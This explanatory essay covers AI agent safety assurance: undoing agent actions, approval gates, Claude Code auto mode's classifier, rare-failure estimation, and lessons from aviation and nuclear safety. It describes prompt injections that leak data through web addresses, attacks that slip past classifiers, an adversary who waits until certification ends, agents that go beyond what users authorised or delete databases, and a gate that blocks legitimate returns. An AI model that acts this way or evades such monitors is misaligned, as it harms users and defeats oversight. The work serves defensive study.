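When engineers can't restore the exact earlier state, they often settle for compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the method to sagas, a technique from database research. A programmer splits a long job into small steps and pairs each with an operation that makes up for it. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel and then can't get a visa, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, but someone still has to pay the cancellation fees.

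Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply this to users who change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that can be compensated for and those that can't be undone. Suppose an agent has compared venues, drafted a guest list, booked a hall for 12 June and emailed the invitations when the user moves the party to the 19th. The agent looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, which is the booking. It keeps the venue research and the guest list, cancels the booking, sends corrections and continues from there.

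If going further back requires more compensation and wastes more work, no other starting point would reduce the total of the two. In tests with simulated tools, this method produced results about as good as starting from scratch and threw away 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

Zhai and his co-authors conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". A better model can't recall a delivered email, but a company can give its agents tools whose effects can be undone, or arrange the work so that the irreversible steps come last. They propose measuring the difficulty by ρ, the share of a task's tools that either change nothing or can be exactly reversed. They derive that, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* of an agent's *n* steps will be difficult or impossible to undo, but this holds only if the agent uses every tool about equally often. If one tool in ten is irreversible,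 ρ is 0.9 whether the agent uses that tool once or at every second step.

Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the message afterwards. The classification should depend on what the email contained. A correction is enough for a wrong date, but it doesn't help a patient whose medical file went to a stranger. If the email contained a password, the owner can change it to stop further use, but can't undo whatever the recipient has already done with it.

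Payments are hard to undo because a refund is a new transaction, and it usually needs the cooperation of whoever received the money. If an agent crashes just after paying an invoice and restarts from a state saved just before, it has no memory of the payment and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, warns of such duplicates and finds that only 27 of the 435 works it examined provide any way to roll back. A log of completed payments, kept outside the agent's memory, would let the agent check whether it had already paid.

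Compensation also gets harder when several agents work on the same data, because undoing one agent's step may disrupt another agent's work that depends on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore has a company classify actions in advance and explicitly authorise any that nobody can compensate for. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an undo screen that marks the effects it can't reverse. Without these marks, a user who clicks "undo" may reasonably assume that this also recalls an email the agent has sent.

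### Looking for a way back before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested a gate that refuses an action unless it can first find a way to reverse it. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down which other tool would reverse or compensate for it, on what conditions and at what loss. When the agent proposes an action, the gate searches these entries for a sequence of recovery steps and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal gets *w*, the person's confidence in the entry. Compensation that loses a fraction *l* gets w × (1 − l), and a step that can't be undone gets 0. The score of the whole sequence π is that of its weakest step *u*:

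φ(π) = min φ(u).

The gate refuses any action that scores below 0.80. For example, if the person is 95% confident that a cancellation works and cancelling loses a tenth of the value, the action scores 0.855 and passes. Adding one irreversible step brings the score to zero.

Kang and her co-authors tried the gate on six models, which served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 with airline customers. But GPT-OSS-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop, where the gate often blocked returns and exchanges. A customer who sends back a pair of shoes wants the return to be final. The gate can judge from an action's irreversibility how serious a mistake would be, but not whether the action is a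 mistake.

Even the airline gains may have come from caution alone. In a comparison where the gate had no usable recovery entries and so refused nearly every change, the model gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full set of entries. Kang and colleagues accept that they haven't shown any benefit over refusing everything, and that task scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

### Asking before acting

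Waghmare and Sufi's gate requires a person to approve any action rated R2 or above. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 949 of which contained a prompt injection. The attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. The gate would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule requiring approval before the agent changes anything would have paused 18.

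The other 11 actions all involved opening a web page, which can leak data through the web address. For instance, an injected instruction could make the agent add a customer's details to the end of the address. Once an agent has read any data, the gate therefore treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the gate paused only 18 of the 29, the same as the simple rule.

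The gate missed none of the 29 cases, but by the rule of three, its miss rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 10%. The attackers also didn't know about the gate, so they had no reason to design attacks to get past it.

In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. That is only nine more than under the simple rule, but either would be a burden. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a request. A looser rule that required approval only for the most serious actions would have cut the requests to 1,087 but paused only 9 of the 29 attacks, and any pause prevents harm only if the person then refuses.

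### What people approve

People asked to approve an agent's commands seldom refuse. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Early in a session they refused about 17% of the commands, but testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5%. At 1.6 requests per run, someone supervising agents like those in the replay would reach 50 requests after 32 runs.

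The testers were in a test environment and may have been less careful than they would be with their own company's database. But Claude Code users also approve 97% of permission requests in their own work. Most of those requests are harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones users approve. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. People seem to read what they are approving when the decision is substantial and infrequent, which is a good reason to save permission requests for the few actions that nobody can undo.

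### How auto mode screens actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except in a configuration used with health data.

Claude Code's auto mode allows reading and searching without a check because they change nothing, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The mode also allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and reverse through version control. A classifier checks other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages or changing files elsewhere.

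The classifier applies more than twenty blocking rules. Some cover irreversible losses, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, overwriting a project's shared history or sending internal data outside. Others cover switching off logs or using login details the agent happened to find. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue its way past the check. It also leaves out the web pages and files the agent has read, because they may contain injected instructions, and uses a separate probe to scan them.

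If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

The check has two stages. A quick first stage gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it blocks, a second stage reasons about the same material and can overrule it. Anthropic published error rates for each stage.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
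|---|---|---|
| **Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions)** | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| **Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases of an overeager agent)** | 6.6% | 17% |
| **Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases)** | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool usable by cutting mistaken blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. That may be a sensible trade for reversible actions. For permanent ones, a company might prefer to have a person check whatever the first stage blocks. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

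In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who writes "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) supports this diagnosis. In its tests, Claude Code's checker missed 67% of the actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and the checkers in the rival products Codex and Qwen Code missed 92% and 80%. When the checkers also received an explicit statement of what the user had authorised, the miss rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20 to 26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code, and the checkers blocked fewer permitted actions. Switching to a stronger model produced no such improvement.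 The figures can't be used to rank the products, because they were tested on different actions, and Claude Code on only 24. But users can apparently prevent many misses by writing down exactly what the agent may delete.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. It now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and is instructed never to approve sending secrets or code to outsiders. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. On a set of artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier now misses 7%, down from 12%.

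### The remaining 11%

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands planted in the same study and missed 116. The testers had approved 910.

Adding the testers' approval to auto mode would have helped very little. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers had refused six. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 (13.6%). A company that wants a second check on permanent actions therefore needs a person who carefully examines a few of those actions.

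The harm from an 11% miss rate depends on whether the owner can recover the deleted data. Suppose a company's agents attempt 50 dangerous deletions a year. Auto mode would miss five or six of them. With good backups, the company would need five or six restores, perhaps a few days' work. If the data exists nowhere else, the chance of a permanent loss passes 50% at the sixth attempt, assuming the misses are independent. The 89% catch rate applies to planted commands that nobody had designed to fool the classifier, whereas Rehberger's tailored attack got past auto mode in most runs.

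Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. Users chose their own mode, so the tasks may have differed, but the result was in the same direction as the study's.

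Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. When an agent needs that access, a backup can reduce the risk much more than a somewhat better classifier would. If auto mode misses 11% of dangerous deletions and one restore in 100 fails, about one dangerous deletion in 900 is permanent. This assumes the classifier and the restore fail independently. They didn't at PocketOS, where a single command deleted the database and the backups stored with it.

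A delay similarly keeps a deletion reversible for a while. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A company could also hold an agent's outgoing emails and payments for an hour. But a delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. PocketOS noticed its deletion at once, but a company may not miss an old archive for months. The PocketOS deletion also happened on a Friday, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday.

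## How much can testing show about a failure that must never happen?

If a company can neither back up nor delay what a system does, the system must never fail, and the company will want to test whether it does. The most critical equipment in aviation is expected to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one unit, or 34 years with 10,000 units running at once, provided that none of them fails and nobody changes the software in the meantime.

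### Looking for a shortcut

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the ways engineers hoped to avoid such long tests. Software fails when an input triggers a fault that was there from the start, not because it wears out. Butler and Finelli's example was a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second and may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict as one failure in a billion hours. With one unit on test, a controller that just met this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.

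Engineers can try to predict a program's failure rate from how fast it improves as they remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter, so the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, because the remaining bugs would be so rare. The trend would also have to continue for 11 orders of magnitude beyond the data.

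Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately, run all three versions, and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, which testers can check in about a month at one run per second. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs, or once in roughly 90 million hours. A month of testing then seems to establish a failure rate that would take thousands of years to test directly.

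The calculation leaves out common-cause failures. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Testers can't measure the rate of joint failures directly either, because joint failures must be as rare as failures of the whole system. If two versions failed together on average once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would have a 92% chance of including no joint failure.

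Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, they can reach the same target in 1.3 years. To use this exception for an AI system that makes one irrevocable decision a day, testers would need millions of realistic cases, and someone would have to judge whether each decision was right.

For faster systems, Butler and Finelli saw two options: lower the requirement to a level that tests can confirm, or stop trying to establish the failure rate by experiment. Engineers who took the second option could still use redundant versions of a program or formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. But they would have to choose between these methods by reasoning or extrapolation, because no feasible experiment can show which works better at such low failure rates.

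### What else could justify confidence

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a perfect test. If someone starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

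t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a 95% chance of running another 53. To have a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failure, it must first run for a billion hours of testing without failure. Justifying a much stronger claim requires having had good reasons to trust the program before the test.

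Littlewood and Strigini considered what those reasons might be. One is the developer's record, but even if all ten of its previous systems met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 8% chance of falling short. Another is a mathematical proof, which can cover every input. But the proof may contain a mistake, and the formal description it relies on may leave out something important about the program or its surroundings. Combining a proof, a good record and a long test would justify more confidence than any one of them, but not enough to make up several orders of magnitude.

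Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommended designs that make strong evidence easier to get. They advised engineers to keep a system simple, change little from one version to the next and put the safety-critical function in a small, separate part. Engineers should also try to arrange the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be ultra-reliable, much as a company does when it keeps its backups out of an AI agent's reach. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem.

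In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now about whether the tests were valid, since an error in the simulation or in the program that checks the answers can invalidate any number of failure-free hours. They also complained that other writers credited them with a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

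They also argued that careful development is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it has a particular failure rate. The difference matters for systems that run for a long time. Someone who is justifiably 99% sure that a program is free of faults can give it at least a 99% chance of never failing, however long it runs. With even a tiny constant failure rate, a failure becomes more likely the longer the program runs. But nobody could claim that a language model is free of faults, because its users see it make mistakes every day.

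### Driverless cars

Testing can provide enough evidence when failures are more common and many units run at once. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

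Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has since covered almost that distance, largely by carrying passengers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo's 270 million miles provide a lot of evidence about injury crashes. If human drivers have, say, four injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 1,080 over that distance, and Waymo's cars about 190. Luck would rarely change Waymo's total by more than about 30. The main doubt is whether Waymo chose a fair comparison, since the result depends on which human drivers, roads and crash reports it used.

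Deaths are much rarer. At the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 270 million miles of driving would lead to about three deaths. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance of causing none in that distance, and a 21% chance of causing at most one. If Waymo's cars also reduced deaths by 82%, the expected number would be about 0.5. A single death would therefore be consistent with either a large improvement or none. The national rate also includes country roads and motorways, where crashes are more often fatal, so a fair standard for city taxis would probably be a lower death rate, which would take more miles to demonstrate.

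A few more years of driving could show whether a self-driving fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths, and a fleet that reduced deaths by 82% would cause about two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have only about a 0.1% chance of causing two or fewer. However, those miles will have come from many versions of the software, and a new version can introduce a new fault.

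Society can absorb the crashes that happen while it waits for this evidence. The same method would not work for a failure that nobody could recover from, because the evidence would come only after such failures had happened.

### Estimating a rare answer from a model that gives it often

Unlike road testers, developers of language models can alter a model so that it fails more often, then correct for the alteration when estimating the original model's failure rate. They need such a method because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each question, it gave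 at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, and even that many will usually miss a one-in-a-million event. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling. They made an unsafe copy of each model by adjusting its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so that it refused less often. They then drew *k* answers from the copy and estimated the original's chance of answering harmfully as

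(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the copy does. If the copy gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each one counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The method matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

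The estimates depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. Another model reworded the question 25 times without trying to craft an attack, and one of the new versions raised the chance to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be useless for another. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

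### Forecasting the worst query

A developer also has to worry about questions that nobody has asked yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how bad the worst query would be among far more queries than they had tested. They measured each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. They assumed that, for large *n*,

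−log Q(n) = c n⁻ᵏ,

and fitted the constants *c* and *k* to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample and how they grow with its size. Hughes and colleagues' power law for repeated jailbreaks has the same form, but there *N* counts tries at the same requests, whereas here *n* counts different queries.

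Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in *n* then multiplies −log Q(n) by two thirds. Extending the line to 100,000 queries predicts that the worst query will produce a dangerous answer about once in 60 tries, even though a test of 1,000 queries might have produced none.

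Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on Claude models, using queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but larger misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries. In most of these tests, they measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions.

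The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but a popular model may receive billions. They also assumed that later queries would be of the same kind as the test queries. That may hold for ordinary users if the developer draws the test queries from recent traffic, but adaptive attackers look for queries unlike those the developer has tested.

### Estimating what nobody has observed

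The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, studies even rarer events. Its paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that counting failures in a random sample can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because the count will almost always be zero in both cases.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares several methods for estimating the probability of a very simple behaviour, producing one particular token. The benchmark uses language models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Parulekar and Liu measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model. At the bottom of the range, the "true" probability is therefore based on only about four occurrences.

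Two of Wu and Hilton's estimators search for inputs that produce the token and correct for the bias this introduces, but for the rarest tokens they often found no such inputs and returned zero. A third splits each recorded set of the model's activations into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then pairs every first part with every remainder, so *n* recordings yield n² combinations. This treats the two parts as independent, which they aren't, and the estimates were usually too high.

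Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into steps that aren't rare. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, can be split into nine successive steps with a one-in-ten chance each. The program starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats until enough produce it. It then multiplies the shares that survived each step to get the estimate. These estimates were less biased, but they rely on a simplified description of how activations normally vary. Where that description fitted badly, some estimates were far too low.

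The best estimator depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Parulekar and Liu's method did as well as the older one or better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and worse when underestimates counted much more. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure should probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate the risk.

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center published a way to estimate the probability of a neural network's rare outputs without running any inputs through it. The method, from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues' *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), starts with a mathematical description of the possible inputs and calculates approximately how each layer of the network changes it. Using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, the researchers estimated probabilities 100 times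 smaller than that many samples could detect, with a relative error below 30%. They hope developers will eventually be able to train models to avoid disasters that never occur in the training data. So far, the method is accurate only for simple networks with random weights and random inputs. Training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't yet handle, so nobody can use it to certify a working chatbot.

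### An adversary who waits for the certificate

Even a perfect estimate describes a system only under test conditions. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) considers an adversary who does nothing until the test is over. Singh compares this to the defeat devices some carmakers installed, which kept emissions low during official tests but not on the road.

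In Singh's model, an evaluator tests a system, issues a certificate that nobody can withdraw, and stops watching. The adversary can interfere with the system throughout but leaves it alone until the certificate appears. Until then, the evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would have produced, so no analysis of the results can reveal the adversary. After certification, such an adversary can cause an expected number of extra violations of at least

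H(v − p)(1 − γ).

*H* is the number of further trials that the certificate allows without inspection. In each trial, the chance of a violation is *v* if the adversary attacks and *p* otherwise. γ is the highest acceptable chance of failing to certify an unattacked system, so a system whose adversary is waiting to attack is certified with probability at least 1 − γ.

For example, suppose a certificate allows an agent to carry out 1,000 uninspected tasks. Attacks succeed half the time, an unattacked agent commits a violation in 1% of tasks, and the evaluator certifies at least 95% of unattacked agents. The adversary can cause 1,000 × 0.49 × 0.95, or about 466, extra violations. The evaluator could reduce this number by certifying fewer good systems or allowing fewer uninspected tasks. Testing for another year before issuing the same certificate wouldn't reduce it, because the formula doesn't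 depend on the length of the test.

The bound applies only if the adversary can tell when certification happens, can make the system look completely normal until certification ends, and still has access afterwards. Removing the adversary's access would therefore help where more testing wouldn't. The adversary could be an outsider who controls a web page that the agent reads, so the model needn't be deceptive.

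Stricter tests also quickly require many more trials. In one of Singh's robot simulations, the reference rate for robots coming too close together was 45%. To distinguish that rate from 46%, an evaluator would need about 22,942 trials on average, compared with the 40 allotted in the experiment. This assumes that the evaluator certifies a system at 45% at least 95% of the time, and one at 46% no more than 0.625% of the time. Halving the margin would roughly quadruple the number of trials. The extra trials would give a more precise measurement of the system during the test, but the adversary could still wait until the test was over to act.

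Singh tested the idea on an agent handling bank tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment. All 48 test histories led to a certificate. Singh then continued each history in two ways, once for four tasks with prompt injections and once for four tasks without them. The agent broke a security rule in 96 of 192 attacked tasks and in none of the 191 unattacked tasks that finished. If the one task that timed out counts as a violation, the attacks caused 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29. The formula predicts two, with *H* at 4, *v* at one half, and *p* and γ at zero. The test used only one older model, GPT-4.1 mini, and a more resistant agent would have a lower *v*.

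An adversary may not need to see the certificate. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attacks and received only unreliable hints about whether the evaluation was still running. The model caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random. This result is less certain than the main one, because the difference could be due to chance if Singh counts the unfinished runs in the least favourable way.

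### Watching after certification

An evaluator who keeps monitoring after certification can catch an adversary who waited until then to attack. Singh's monitor compares the number of violations with a reference rate set in advance, and permanently stops the agent once the evidence of a higher rate is strong enough. It tests for many possible attack rates at once, because an adversary can attack too rarely to trigger a monitor designed for a single rate. The monitor limits the number of violations above the reference rate, and this limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so it rises a little more than tenfold when there are 100 times as many tasks.

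The attacked agent committed an average of 12.00 violations in 24 tasks without the monitor and 3.81 with it, even though the adversary knew the rule and could see the monitor's current score. A monitor designed for a single attack rate allowed an average of 4.71. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 unattacked runs, but by the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

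Much of the improvement came from switching the agent off. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 attacked runs, and the agent carried out an average of 12.21 tasks per run instead of 24. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, doing fewer tasks would by itself have reduced the violations to about six per run. The rest of the reduction suggests that the adversary also attacked less often to avoid setting off the alarm.

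The monitor can act only on violations that have already happened. If each violation sends a customer's file to a stranger, about four files will have leaked by the time the monitor stops the agent.

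## What do aviation, nuclear safety and cryptography require when failure is unacceptable?

A monitor can stop an AI agent after about four leaks, but that approach would not work on an airliner, where the first failure can kill everyone on board. Engineers who design aircraft, reactors and nuclear weapons calculate failure probabilities, but they also follow rules about how to arrange a system's parts, however unlikely each part is to fail. Cryptographers must also ensure that their failure probabilities hold when someone is trying to break the system.

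### One in a billion, and no single failure

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which the US aviation regulator wrote for aircraft manufacturers, gives a limit for each severity of failure.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| **Major** | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
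| **Hazardous** | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| **Catastrophic** | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to the British regulators who certified Concorde. Severe accidents then happened about once in a million flight hours, and the regulators blamed roughly a tenth of them on the aircraft's systems. They therefore set a limit of one in 10 million hours for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe in at most 100 ways, and gave each an equal share of the limit.

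A limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each type of catastrophic failure still allows some catastrophes. Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years. A type of failure exactly at the limit would have a 7% chance of happening in that fleet. If there were 100 such types, all at the limit, the fleet would have seven or eight catastrophes on average. The FAA doesn't treat the figures as targets for accident rates, and it won't accept a good calculation if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

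Aviation regulation also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Engineers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability". Manufacturers can't use a design in which one broken part would bring down the plane, even if they calculate that the part breaks only once in a trillion hours. The main exception is for failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, and manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for this exception.

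This rule also makes the one-in-a-billion figure easier to support. Nobody can test one part for the three billion hours that the rule of three requires, but 300,000 hours without a failure is enough to show that a part fails less than once in 100,000 hours. If two such parts fail independently, both would fail in the same hour less than once in ten billion hours. Engineers therefore have to argue that the failures are independent, instead of running the three-billion-hour test.

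Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can measure independence at such low rates either. The FAA deals with this by requiring the manufacturer to show that failures are independent. Otherwise, they count as one. Engineers therefore check the aircraft zone by zone for equipment that a single leak or careless repair could damage together. They also study outside events, such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and design or maintenance mistakes that could affect every copy of a part.

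### The single sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its MCAS system pushed the nose down if this angle became too steep, but it relied on only one sensor at a time. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, false data from a single sensor made MCAS force two aircraft into repeated dives. The two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people (The Washington Times, 2020).

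The rule against single failures should have prevented this, but it covers only catastrophic failures, and Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as Major. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that one sensor was acceptable because the analysis hadn't rated MCAS as hazardous. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption, which followed FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610, the first aircraft to crash, took longer. Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew were wrong, especially when MCAS activated repeatedly.

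The single sensor was one of several causes. Investigators listed nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016, giving it greater authority over the aircraft, and didn't tell the FAA office that supervised the company. According to ASIS International, the committee also found that Boeing withheld test data in which a test pilot had judged an MCAS event "catastrophic".

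The FAA's review of the aircraft (2020) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue. MCAS now acts only if two sensors agree. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, said the changes "make it impossible for these accident scenarios to reoccur". Requiring agreement protects against a false reading from one sensor, but not against ice or a repair mistake that affects both sensors in the same way.

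A company that uses AI agents could make a similar mistake by rating an agent's errors as minor because it expects a person to catch them. In Anthropic's study, people missed most of the dangerous commands. The FAA now wants manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

### When the backups fail together

US regulators introduced a related rule for nuclear reactors, the single-failure criterion, in the mid-1960s. It requires that a safety system, such as emergency core cooling, still do its job after any one of its components fails. Designers usually comply by installing spares, for example two pumps where one would be enough.

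In a published assessment, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concedes that the criterion "has not always succeeded in assuring adequate reliability". Spare pumps don't help if they all depend on the same power supply, if one fire can reach them all, or if the staff make the same mistake with each. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami disabled all but one of the plant's emergency diesel generators. By then, American regulators had added separate rules for some common-cause failures, including a loss of power to the whole plant and a failure of the automatic shutdown.

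The criterion can be too strict as well as too weak. The NRC assessment notes that some of the required spares may add a burden while hardly reducing the risk. The criterion can't identify these spares because it ignores how likely each failure is. Regulators need probabilities to see where extra equipment would reduce risk the most, but they also need structural rules because the probabilities may be wrong.

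### One in a million, given the accident

A nuclear weapon contains ordinary explosive, which a fire or a plane crash can set off. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires every weapon to be one-point safe. This means that if the explosive starts to detonate at a single point, as it might in an accident, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The weapon must meet this limit through its basic design, without relying on a safety device.

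The department also limits the overall chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in any one accident. Because the second limit applies per accident, designers don't have to estimate how often bombers crash. A structural rule covers work on the weapons, such as assembly. Every credible chain of events that could end in an unintended detonation must have two independent measures that can each break it. The department prefers removing a hazard to building a barrier, and a barrier to a written procedure. It acknowledges that the word "prevent" "implies an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed".

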